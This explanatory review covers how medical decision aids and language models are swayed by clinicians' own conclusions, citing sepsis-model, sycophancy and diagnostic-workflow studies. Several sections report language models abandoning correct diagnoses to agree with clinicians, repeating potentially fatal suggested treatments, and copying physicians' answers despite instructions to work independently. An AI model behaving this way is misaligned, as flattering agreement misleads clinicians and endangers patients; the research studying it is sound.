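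### Records that contain the clinician's own suspicion

An accurate hospital record can still give an aid little evidence that is independent of the doctor's judgment. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders become part of the patient's record. A model that uses the record may then raise the patient's risk score because of the orders and alert the doctor to a risk she already suspected.

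Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, separate data that reflect a clinician's decision, such as an unusual test order, from data that reflect the patient's body, such as the test result. To show how much a decision can reveal, they cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive for three years than those with normal counts from tests at unusual times. Whatever the result, a blood test in the middle of the night suggests that a clinician was worried.

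To test how well such decisions alone could predict outcomes, the researchers trained models on billing data from 42.9 million hospital stays. The models received each patient's demographic details, information available at admission and the first day's charges. The charges would show that a doctor had ordered a troponin test, which helps diagnose a heart attack, but not the result. The researchers compared the models with published ones that used full medical records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

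The measure is the area under the curve (AUC). For deaths in hospital, it is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | Charges model | Full-record model | Share of the full-record model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
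| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The charges model came close without using any test results. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should beat these benchmarks before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

The comparison is only approximate. The full-record models came from two hospitals and the charges models from 973, so the patients differed. Much of the charges models' accuracy also came from demographic and admission details, which reveal little about what a doctor suspects. Most importantly, the experiment shows that a model can predict well from clinicians' actions, but it doesn't show that full-record models do so. Test orders and test results overlap, so a model with access to both might rely mainly on the results.

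*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how the accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American medical records company Epic, depended on when it made its predictions. The model had scored about 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals, and 4.9% of their hospital stays involved sepsis. For predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. Some of those predictions came after clinicians had recognised the illness, and without them the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

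*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives a figure of 53% for predictions made before a clinician ordered a blood culture. The two figures differ, but neither is evidence that the model could usefully warn clinicians who did not yet suspect sepsis.

Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, told the press that she and her colleagues thought some of the model's data might encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The fall in accuracy is consistent with this, but it could also have occurred because patients are usually less ill before anyone suspects sepsis. Even a model that used only vital signs would probably do worse at that stage. A direct test would be to remove the orders from the record and measure how much the scores changed. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and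 had reported benefits for patients.

A model of this kind can detect most cases without finding any that doctors had missed. Suppose that 100 patients have sepsis and that doctors suspect it in 80 of them and order tests. If the model flags only those 80, because of the orders, it detects 80% of cases but misses the same 20 as the doctors. Its flags would not be a second opinion, though they might still be useful if they brought a junior doctor's concern to a senior doctor's attention.

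The usual way of measuring how early a warning comes can also make these models look better than they are. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics in eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use to mark the start of the illness. A warning 3 hours before that point would count as early, but it would come 4 hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Because all eight patients had sepsis, the survey could not show how many patients without it the clinicians would have treated unnecessarily.

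A model that uses clinicians' actions as input can also give an outdated warning. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still report a high risk because she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find out what the model has detected, although the warning reflects only her own earlier concern.

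### When users leave something out

When people describe their own symptoms to a medical aid, they decide what information it receives, often without knowing which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek, from treatment at home to an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

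When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in about two-thirds to three-quarters of their conversations with users. Users included a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 35% of cases. The models did worse in conversations partly because users left out information. In about half of a small sample of conversations, the user's first message omitted part of the scenario. The models also made mistakes with details that users did give them.

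The second drop, of at least 35 cases, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models typically suggested several conditions, most of them wrong, and users had no reliable way to pick out the right one, so the drop can't fairly be blamed entirely on users ignoring good advice. Better questions from the model could reduce the first drop but not the second. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask for missing details more often, so the size of each drop has probably changed.

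The participants also described a patient from a written scenario. People who are ill know more about their symptoms than a scenario contains, but they may be frightened or in pain, and nobody has selected the important facts for them.

### Do users notice when the input is wrong?

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records about the family. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, and staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as an unplanned test, comparing the scores that staff had seen with the correct ones.

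Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. A low score for a family with a long history could therefore look wrong to someone who had read the file.

Staff may not have discovered the fault. They may have formed their own view of each case and followed it when the score disagreed, without wondering why. The data cannot show which of the two sources mattered more. Staff also acted on some of the wrong scores. But the result shows that users can resist errors in an aid's input without knowing about them, if they have other evidence and use it.

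The Emirates pilots also had other evidence, but they looked at the second weight only to confirm the first, whereas the child-welfare staff had to consider the allegation to do their job. The two weights would have matched on nearly every flight, and a comparison that almost always succeeds can easily become a formality. The LATAM case shows that even an unusual message may not prompt users to question what they entered.

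### Entries chosen for their result

Users sometimes enter a number they know to be inexact. Emirates crews routinely added a tonne to the weight so they would not have to redo the calculation after a small late change. This is cautious, since a heavier aircraft needs more speed and thrust. But the weight in the laptop is then not supposed to match the weight in the aircraft, and the ATSB warns that crews may be less likely to spot an error in a number they have deliberately altered. On the accident flight, the correct figures would have been 361.9 and 362.9 tonnes, so the pilots had to accept a one-tonne difference while checking for errors.

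Instructions can encourage a riskier kind of adjustment. The Boeing manual's advice for the message the LATAM crew saw was to adjust the weight or thrust limit until the computer could calculate the speeds. This meant making real changes, such as loading more fuel or selecting a different thrust setting. But a hurried crew could take it to mean changing entries until the message disappeared, which would remove the only sign that an entry was wrong.

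The clearest evidence of self-interested adjustment comes from banking. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank that used a computed score to approve loans and rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. When an application scored below the cut-off, officers often changed the entries and recalculated the score until the application passed. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests the officers were not just correcting mistakes.

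An approval is less reliable when an officer has tried several versions of an application, even if the scoring formula is sound. Suppose that a bad application has a 5% chance of passing each time an officer enters a new version, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who sees only the approved version cannot tell that the risk of a wrong approval was more than four times the formula's error rate.

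## When the aid is told what the user has concluded

Doctors who ask a language model for a second opinion often include their own diagnosis in the prompt. For example, a doctor might paste in the patient's history, add that she suspects influenza, and ask for a list of possible diagnoses. The model generates its answer from all of this text, so her suspicion can shape the list just as the symptoms in the history can. If influenza comes out on top, she can't tell whether the model would have ranked it first from the history alone.

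Suppose the doctor and the model are each right in 80% of cases. When she is wrong, a model that has not seen her diagnosis makes the same mistake 5% of the time. A model that has seen it repeats it in some share of cases and otherwise works from the history alone:

| Share of cases in which the model repeats her diagnosis | Model's accuracy | Share of her errors it contradicts | Chance she is right if it agrees |
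|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 93% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% | 87% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, she learns nothing from the model's agreement. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the model's accuracy is the same in every row.

### Justified updating and deference

A doctor's opinion is also evidence, and a model that ignored it could lose useful information. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of deference in language models, gives the example of a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reasonable response to new evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's stated view regardless of its merits. On factual questions, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) interprets it as moving further towards the user's belief than that belief justifies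 as evidence.

Suppose the history alone supports a 40% chance of meningitis. Doctors like this one suspect meningitis in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so her suspicion multiplies the odds by four and the probability should rise to about 73%. A model that moves to 95% has deferred to her. If her suspicion rests only on the history that the model has already read, the correct increase is smaller and may be zero.

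Outside such examples, nobody knows the exact figures, and accuracy is an unreliable substitute for them. *BASIL* (2025) found that sycophancy usually reduced a model's error when the model had been giving new evidence too little weight, because the social pressure happened to push it in the right direction.

Deference is easiest to recognise when the user's view has no value as evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models on patients with false beliefs about their illness. In one example, Gemma-3-27B replaced its correct leading diagnosis with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up.

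### Expert and misleading advice in 61 cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of both good and bad input. They took 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed the discussion of the diagnosis. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

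1. The model received only the case.
2. It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the right one, and appropriate next steps.
3. It received a misleading version of the expert's input, without the right diagnosis and with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

For a patient with pernicious anaemia, the expert's steps included a vitamin B12 test. The misleading version instead proposed high-dose corticosteroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and discharge with iron tablets. The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

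The table shows how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list. Some figures combine results that Lopez and colleagues published separately for older and newer cases.

| Model | Case only | With expert input | With misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 87% | 27% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83% | 97% | 81% |
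| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | 70% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 79% | 88% | 79% |

Across the 21 configurations, expert input raised this rate by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the increase was significant in all of them. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the decrease was significant in 14. Expert input also made every configuration more likely to rank the right diagnosis first, while misleading input made 13 less likely to do so.

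The average gain was nearly four times the average loss, but the gain matters less for catching errors. It came in cases where the clinician had already listed the right diagnosis, so anyone reading both lists would have seen it, and the model may have copied it. The loss came in cases where the clinician had missed the diagnosis and only the model could have supplied it. The better ranking could still help a clinician who had listed the right diagnosis but favoured another. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better reasoning from copying.

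The average loss may understate the loss on new cases, because models may have seen some of the published reports in training. On cases from before its training cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking listed the right diagnosis 75% of the time on its own and 76% with misleading input. On later cases, the rate fell from 66% on its own to 59% with misleading input.

Real clinicians' mistakes had a larger effect on GPT-4o. Lopez and colleagues gave it 25 sets of answers in which doctors in an earlier trial had missed the right diagnosis. According to the published counts, GPT-4o listed that diagnosis in 96% of its responses without the doctors' input and 61% with it. Most of the drop came from one case, where the rate fell from 90% to 2%.

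Models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps as potentially harmful, and the published percentages imply that 27 of these could have caused or hastened death. GPT-4o repeated 21 of the 27 in at least one of its 20 answers, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated three. These counts overstate the clinician's influence, because a model may propose some of the same steps on its own. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps was 34 percentage points higher than when it was given the case alone, while Gemini 3 Pro's was at most 0.5 points higher.

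### When the clinician disputes the model's answer

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when a clinician argued with the model. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one. To measure how strongly a switch to the clinician's diagnosis suggests that the clinician is right, we can divide how often the model switched when the clinician was right by how often it switched when the clinician was wrong.

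| Model | Gave way to a correct clinician | Gave way to a mistaken clinician | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 4 |

The odds that the clinician is right barely change when GPT-4o defers to the clinician. They rise about fourfold when GPT-5 defers after reasoning, but GPT-5 also rejects nearly three-quarters of valid corrections. The ratios are approximate because the two columns come from different sets of answers, and the cases a model gets wrong at first are probably harder.

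### The same wrong diagnosis from clinicians and neighbours

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a wrong opinion matters. Seven models received 1,035 cases in stages and gave a diagnosis for each. They then received the same wrong diagnosis, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. They could change their answer or decline to give one.

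The models' final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when the opinion came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours. With the clinicians' opinion, the models replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 4% to 37% of all cases, and 49% to 97% of those replacements, depending on the model, matched the clinicians' suggestion. The two prompts differed slightly in wording, but when the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini was still less accurate with clinicians (65%) than with neighbours (72%).

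Some of this difference is reasonable, since experienced clinicians usually know more than neighbours. A test in which every suggestion is wrong can't show whether following clinicians is a bad policy. Similarly, the students' low accuracy after false reassurance did not prove that they trusted the aid too much.

Fang and colleagues also found that correct opinions helped. They told the models about panels of five clinicians who disagreed, and varied how many of the five supported the right diagnosis. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62% with one supporter to 90% with four. The accuracy of Med42-8B, a small medical model, rose from 20% to 92%, so its answers depended largely on how the panel was split. Most of the models were small, and the two OpenAI models were run with little reasoning, so stronger systems may follow bad advice less often.

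### A trial with 70 physicians

Lopez and colleagues took the doctors' answers from a randomised trial by an overlapping team, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the model's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then pasted in the case with their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a synthesis that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. The AI-first group could also ask for a synthesis.

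| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial reports these figures as diagnostic accuracy, but they are average scores on a 19-point scale that also covered supporting evidence and next steps. The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone is probably the median of 89.5%, rounded. The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement might have come from reconsidering the case.

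Both AI groups scored significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the 3-point difference between the AI groups was not significant. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher than the AI-second group, by 8.9 points. After physicians in the AI-second group consulted the model, their scores on those parts improved in 52 cases and fell in 12.

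The facilitator noticed that the model's supposedly independent analyses resembled what the physicians had written, so the researchers checked 58 of them, half from each group. They compared each analysis with a physician's initial answers from the AI-second group. The analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen those answers and in 3% when it had not. The next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the model had seen the answers and in 24% when it had not.

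The model had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the conversation. The sample covered only two of the six medical cases, and the researchers chose the check after seeing the transcripts. Even so, a difference of 14 in 29 against one in 29 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The check did not measure whether the copied diagnoses were wrong or made the model less accurate.

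In both groups, the first answer could influence the second. Physicians in the AI-first group could see the model's answer before giving their own, and in the AI-second group the model was given the physician's answer before producing its own. Software could keep both answers independent by running the analysis on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician had answered, but the trial did not test this.

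### The argument for withholding the conclusion

The case for keeping the user's conclusion from the aid rests on five premises:

1. Agreement is a useful check only if the aid would probably have disagreed had the user been wrong.
2. Models agree with a wrong conclusion more often after reading it.
3. Telling them to disregard the conclusion does not reliably prevent this.
4. Users can't tell from the answer whether the model copied their conclusion.
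5. The model can assess the case without it.

If all five hold, the aid should first assess the case without the user's conclusion.

The first premise follows from the arithmetic of agreement. The second is true of many models, but to different degrees, since misleading input barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses.

Both clinical studies support the third premise, because the models copied from clinicians despite instructions to work independently. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that such instructions can backfire. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model for yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without details of race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers with those details differed from its answers without them by an average of 3.85 in log odds. Telling it to ignore the details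 increased this gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided had it not known them increased it to 9.24.

Lopez and colleagues got better results with a different kind of prompt, which added a statement that the clinician was not confident and might have made errors. With misleading input, GPT-5 without reasoning then listed the right diagnosis about as often as it did with no clinician input, and expert input still helped. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) similarly found that wrong opinions were especially harmful to the accuracy of some older models when worded confidently. Lopez and colleagues' published example of the misleading prompt with the added statement contains the right diagnosis, probably because of a copying error. If the prompts they tested had contained it, accuracy would have been close to the level with expert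 input.

The fourth premise is plausible, but neither clinical study tested whether clinicians could spot copied diagnoses.

The main objection to the fifth premise is that experts often know things that aren't in the record. A doctor may suspect sepsis because the patient looks grey and answers slowly. If nobody has written those signs down, her diagnosis may be the only evidence of them, and withholding it from the aid removes that evidence.

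The experiments above can't show how much such evidence is worth. In the main tests by Lopez and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, the model had the whole written case and the simulated clinicians had no patient to observe, so the benefits of correct advice did not come from bedside observations. The harm from wrong advice may also be a poor guide to practice, where a clinician's disagreement with the model is more likely to be based on information the model was not given.

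Users could avoid part of this conflict by entering observations instead of conclusions. A doctor who enters "grey skin, slow to answer" instead of "I suspect sepsis" gives the model evidence to weigh against the test results, rather than mainly a conclusion to agree with. But some clinical impressions are hard to put into words, and the record may already reflect the doctor's suspicion through the tests and drugs she has ordered.

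### Withholding, later disclosure and running the aid twice

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the conclusion throughout | The aid can't copy it | The aid can't use or criticise the user's reasoning |
| Disclose it after the aid's first answer | The first answer is independent | The aid may then abandon a correct answer |
| Run the aid with and without it | The user can see what disclosure changed | The change may be justified or not |

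Withholding the user's conclusion from the aid suits a narrow check, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, where users can easily compare the aid's answer with their own. It works less well when the user wants criticism of a treatment plan, because the aid has to read the plan to criticise it.

For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the model is told the user's conclusion only after it has given its own answer. But the models Fang and colleagues tested gave their own diagnosis before receiving a wrong one, and still abandoned many correct answers. The aid's first answer should therefore stay on screen next to any revised one. A synthesis that replaces it could hide the disagreement the user most needs to see. Showing the aid's answer before the user has decided may also influence the user, which the next section discusses.

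Running the aid twice requires two separate conversations. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool to send a question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of themselves. The models usually accepted the copy's answer, but sometimes overrode it in the user's favour. A clinical system could show both answers to the physician instead of letting the model choose.

If the model supports the physician's diagnosis whether or not it has been told what she concluded, its agreement does not depend on being told. If it supports the diagnosis only when told, she should ask it which finding justifies the change. If it can cite only her opinion, its agreement is no reason for her to feel more confident. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers may differ by chance, and several runs of each kind would give a clearer comparison.

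Repeating only the informed run can filter out advice that the model copies inconsistently. Lopez and colleagues found that keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 answers removed most of the harmful suggestions and kept 73% of the helpful ones. The average share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32% to 5%. The 32% includes any step that appeared even once in 20 answers, so the benefit is smaller for someone who would otherwise ask only once. A majority vote can't remove advice that the model copies consistently, and GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps after the vote.

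None of these studies has compared the three arrangements with clinicians.

### Effects on clinicians

The studies by Lopez and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not whether clinicians trusted or followed a model that agreed by copying their conclusion. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians may scrutinise an output less if it reinforces what they already suspect. This warning is an inference from research on confirmation bias. The melanoma study by Wies and colleagues supports it indirectly, since clinicians rarely corrected a wrong diagnosis when the AI was also wrong, but that AI had examined only the image, not the clinicians' diagnoses.

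Everett and colleagues measured clinicians' scores, attitudes and changes to their answers, but they did not measure trust after each case or report compliance and reliance separately. Nearly all the physicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own diagnoses (97% in the AI-second group and 96% in the AI-first group). If copied agreement had caused this, the effect should have been stronger in the AI-second group, but with almost everyone agreeing, the question could hardly have shown a difference.

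*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how 46 physicians' answers changed with a language model's help. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. The study compared assisted with unassisted answers, so it does not isolate the effect of telling the model what the physician thinks.

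The most direct evidence that such feedback affects people comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), in which 557 members of the public tried to work out a hidden rule from examples such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another example. If someone guessed "increases by two", for instance, 8-10-12 would fit the guess without showing that it was too narrow.

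Of the participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even numbers regardless of their guess. The ordinary chatbot also raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become surer of a wrong idea if they mistook examples chosen to fit it for independent evidence. Physicians have training and other sources to check against, so the effect may differ in size for them. A direct test would show physicians agreement either from a model that had seen their diagnosis or from one that had not, and count how often they kept a wrong diagnosis.

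## Advice before the decision, after it, or only on disagreement

A doctor's first answer can lose its independence too, if she sees the model's answer before she has formed a view. Designers control this through the timing of the advice, and researchers have compared three arrangements:

1. The aid displays its advice together with the evidence, before the user decides.
2. The user records a provisional decision, then sees the advice and may revise the decision.
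3. The user decides, and the software displays an alert only if its own result differs from that decision.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* explains that researchers who study lung scans call an aid a "concurrent reader" if it gives advice before the decision and a "second reader" if it gives advice after it. Other researchers call these one-step and two-step workflows, or ex-ante and ex-post advice.

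### Silence as confirmation

In the third arrangement, the user's decision affects whether an alert appears, but not what the aid recognises in a photograph. If no alert appears, the aid has found a match when the pharmacist accepted the bottle, or a mismatch when she rejected it. The absence of an alert therefore gives her the same information as a message of agreement would.

Kim and colleagues used this arrangement in one block of their 2026 experiment with 50 pharmacists. The table shows how often the aid agreed with the pharmacists' first decisions. Counts that were swapped in the published table are corrected here.

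| First decision | Fill | Aid agreed (no alert) | Aid disagreed (alert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Right | 2,742 | 769 |
| Accept | Wrong | 22 | 95 |
| Reject | Right | 29 | 99 |
| Reject | Wrong | 950 | 68 |

Of the 3,628 fills that pharmacists first accepted, 3.2% were wrong. Of the 2,764 that they accepted without triggering an alert, 0.8% were wrong. The absence of an alert was therefore evidence that the fill was right, but only because the aid was working. If the software crashes or the camera fails, the pharmacist gets no alert even when the fill is wrong. A short message of agreement after each decision would let her distinguish agreement from a failure of the aid.

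The aid was right much less often when it gave an alert than when it did not. Its advice was right in 81% of all the trials in the table, but in only 19% of those in which it disagreed with the pharmacist. Pharmacists' first decisions were right 95% of the time, so most disagreements were the aid's mistakes.

An aid at its normal accuracy would have the same problem. If it displayed all its advice, the community pharmacy described earlier, with 1,215 prescriptions a week, would get about 18 correct warnings and 18 false alarms. Suppose the pharmacist catches nine in ten wrong bottles herself and accepts every right one. If the aid alerted her only when it disagreed with her, about 2 correct warnings would remain, along with all 18 false alarms. Those 2 matter most because they concern wrong bottles she was about to dispense, but she would have to pick them out from about 20 alerts.

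### Trust after a mistaken challenge

Each pharmacist completed three blocks of 100 checks, in an order that varied between pharmacists. The aid's checkboxes appeared with the images in one block and only on disagreement in another. The remaining block had no aid.

Timing made a clear difference only when the aid misread a correct fill and advised rejecting it:

| How the pharmacist encountered the error | Estimated change in trust |
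|---|---|
| The aid challenged a correct decision to accept | −18.1 |
| The wrong advice appeared before the decision | −16.0 |
| The pharmacist and the aid both wrongly rejected the fill | −10.8 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss was smallest in the last row because the pharmacist and the aid shared the blame. Those bottles may also have looked wrong, which would make the aid's error seem more excusable. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 29 such cases, with a 95% confidence interval of a 5.6 to 16.0 point loss.

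The first and last rows depend on what the pharmacists had answered, so the bottles and pharmacists in them may also differ in other ways. Comparing the two whole blocks avoids this problem. When the aid misread correct fills, trust fell by 17.8 points in the disagreement block and 16.0 in the advice-first block. The difference is statistically significant but is less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. As in the group's earlier trial, the statistical model may overstate how certain this result is.

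The paper's largest effect was on how far trust moved in either direction. It moved an average of 15.8 points after an alert, 6.1 when advice came first and 2.8 when the aid stayed silent. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that interruptions strongly influence trust, but the aid was also wrong far more often when it raised an alert. Its errors moved trust by 15.8 points on average and its successes by 3.0. Even if timing had no effect, the share of errors in each condition would produce movements of about 13.4, 5.3 and 3.2 points respectively.

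When the aid silently approved a wrong fill and the pharmacist accepted it, trust fell by about 11 points, according to the published averages. This figure comes from only 22 cases, and Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of the timing of advice on trust after wrong approvals.

Every alert contradicted the pharmacist and interrupted the work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of interruption. Also interrupting pharmacists to confirm that the aid agreed would help separate them. The experiment measured trust ratings, not later behaviour, so it does not show whether a pharmacist who lost 18 points of trust dismissed the next alert. The response to errors weakened by about 0.4 points with each error, but at the aid's normal accuracy pharmacists would see errors too rarely to get used to them quickly.

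### Does deciding first make users more accurate?

The best evidence for asking users to decide first comes from Yin and colleagues' *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some saw an AI's advice alongside the clinical information, some saw it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received no advice. Diagnoses were most accurate when advice came after the initial diagnosis and least accurate without advice. Physicians who had diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

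Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found no such advantage. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw them only after marking their own findings.

| | Advice with the image | Advice after a first decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
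| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

Radiologists who saw the AI's advice first followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be much alike, so the triangle probably explains any sudden jump there in how often radiologists marked them. The jump was 24 percentage points when the advice came first and 11 when it came second.

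Kim and colleagues cite this study as showing better performance when advice comes first, but the one-point difference in accuracy was not significant. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

The radiologists who decided first hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgments, including only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. This seems too cautious, because the published rates imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. The radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's in 11% of cases, and their overall error rate was 10%, compared with 6% for the AI. Since a finding is either present or absent, one side must be right in every disagreement, so the AI must have been right about twice as often to produce that gap.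 "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists, on images the researchers had chosen because those radiologists often disagreed about them.

Other experiments, including the trial by Everett and colleagues, found little difference in accuracy between giving advice before the decision and giving it after. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, and junior specialists working alone did so in 35%. Five junior specialists who diagnosed each case first and then reviewed PULSE's answer scored 48% to 56%. Three others who had PULSE's answer from the start scored 45% to 60%, and three less experienced residents scored 49% to 62%.

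Diagnosing first did seem to make doctors' results follow PULSE's more closely, the opposite of what the X-ray study found. Across cases, the correlation between these doctors' performance and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for doctors who had PULSE from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors are drawn towards the AI's answer when it comes late but treat early advice as one more source of ideas. However, the two groups were small and made up of different doctors, some with less training, so personal differences could explain much of the gap.

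### Why the results might conflict

Reopening a decision takes more effort in some tasks than in others. The veterinary radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings, most of which they had left at the default answer of "no". The doctors working with PULSE had one leading diagnosis and three alternatives to reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues liken returning to a finished image to recovering from an interruption. The radiologists in the two-step group also rated the AI lower for speed.

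The advice also differed in content. A doctor who has not considered a rare disease may recognise it when an AI names it, and can then check it against the test results. The physicians in the study by Yin and colleagues could also examine the AI's reasoning. The veterinary radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score, which gave them little to check beyond the image they had just examined. PULSE was also far more accurate than the junior specialists, so they had more to gain from changing their minds.

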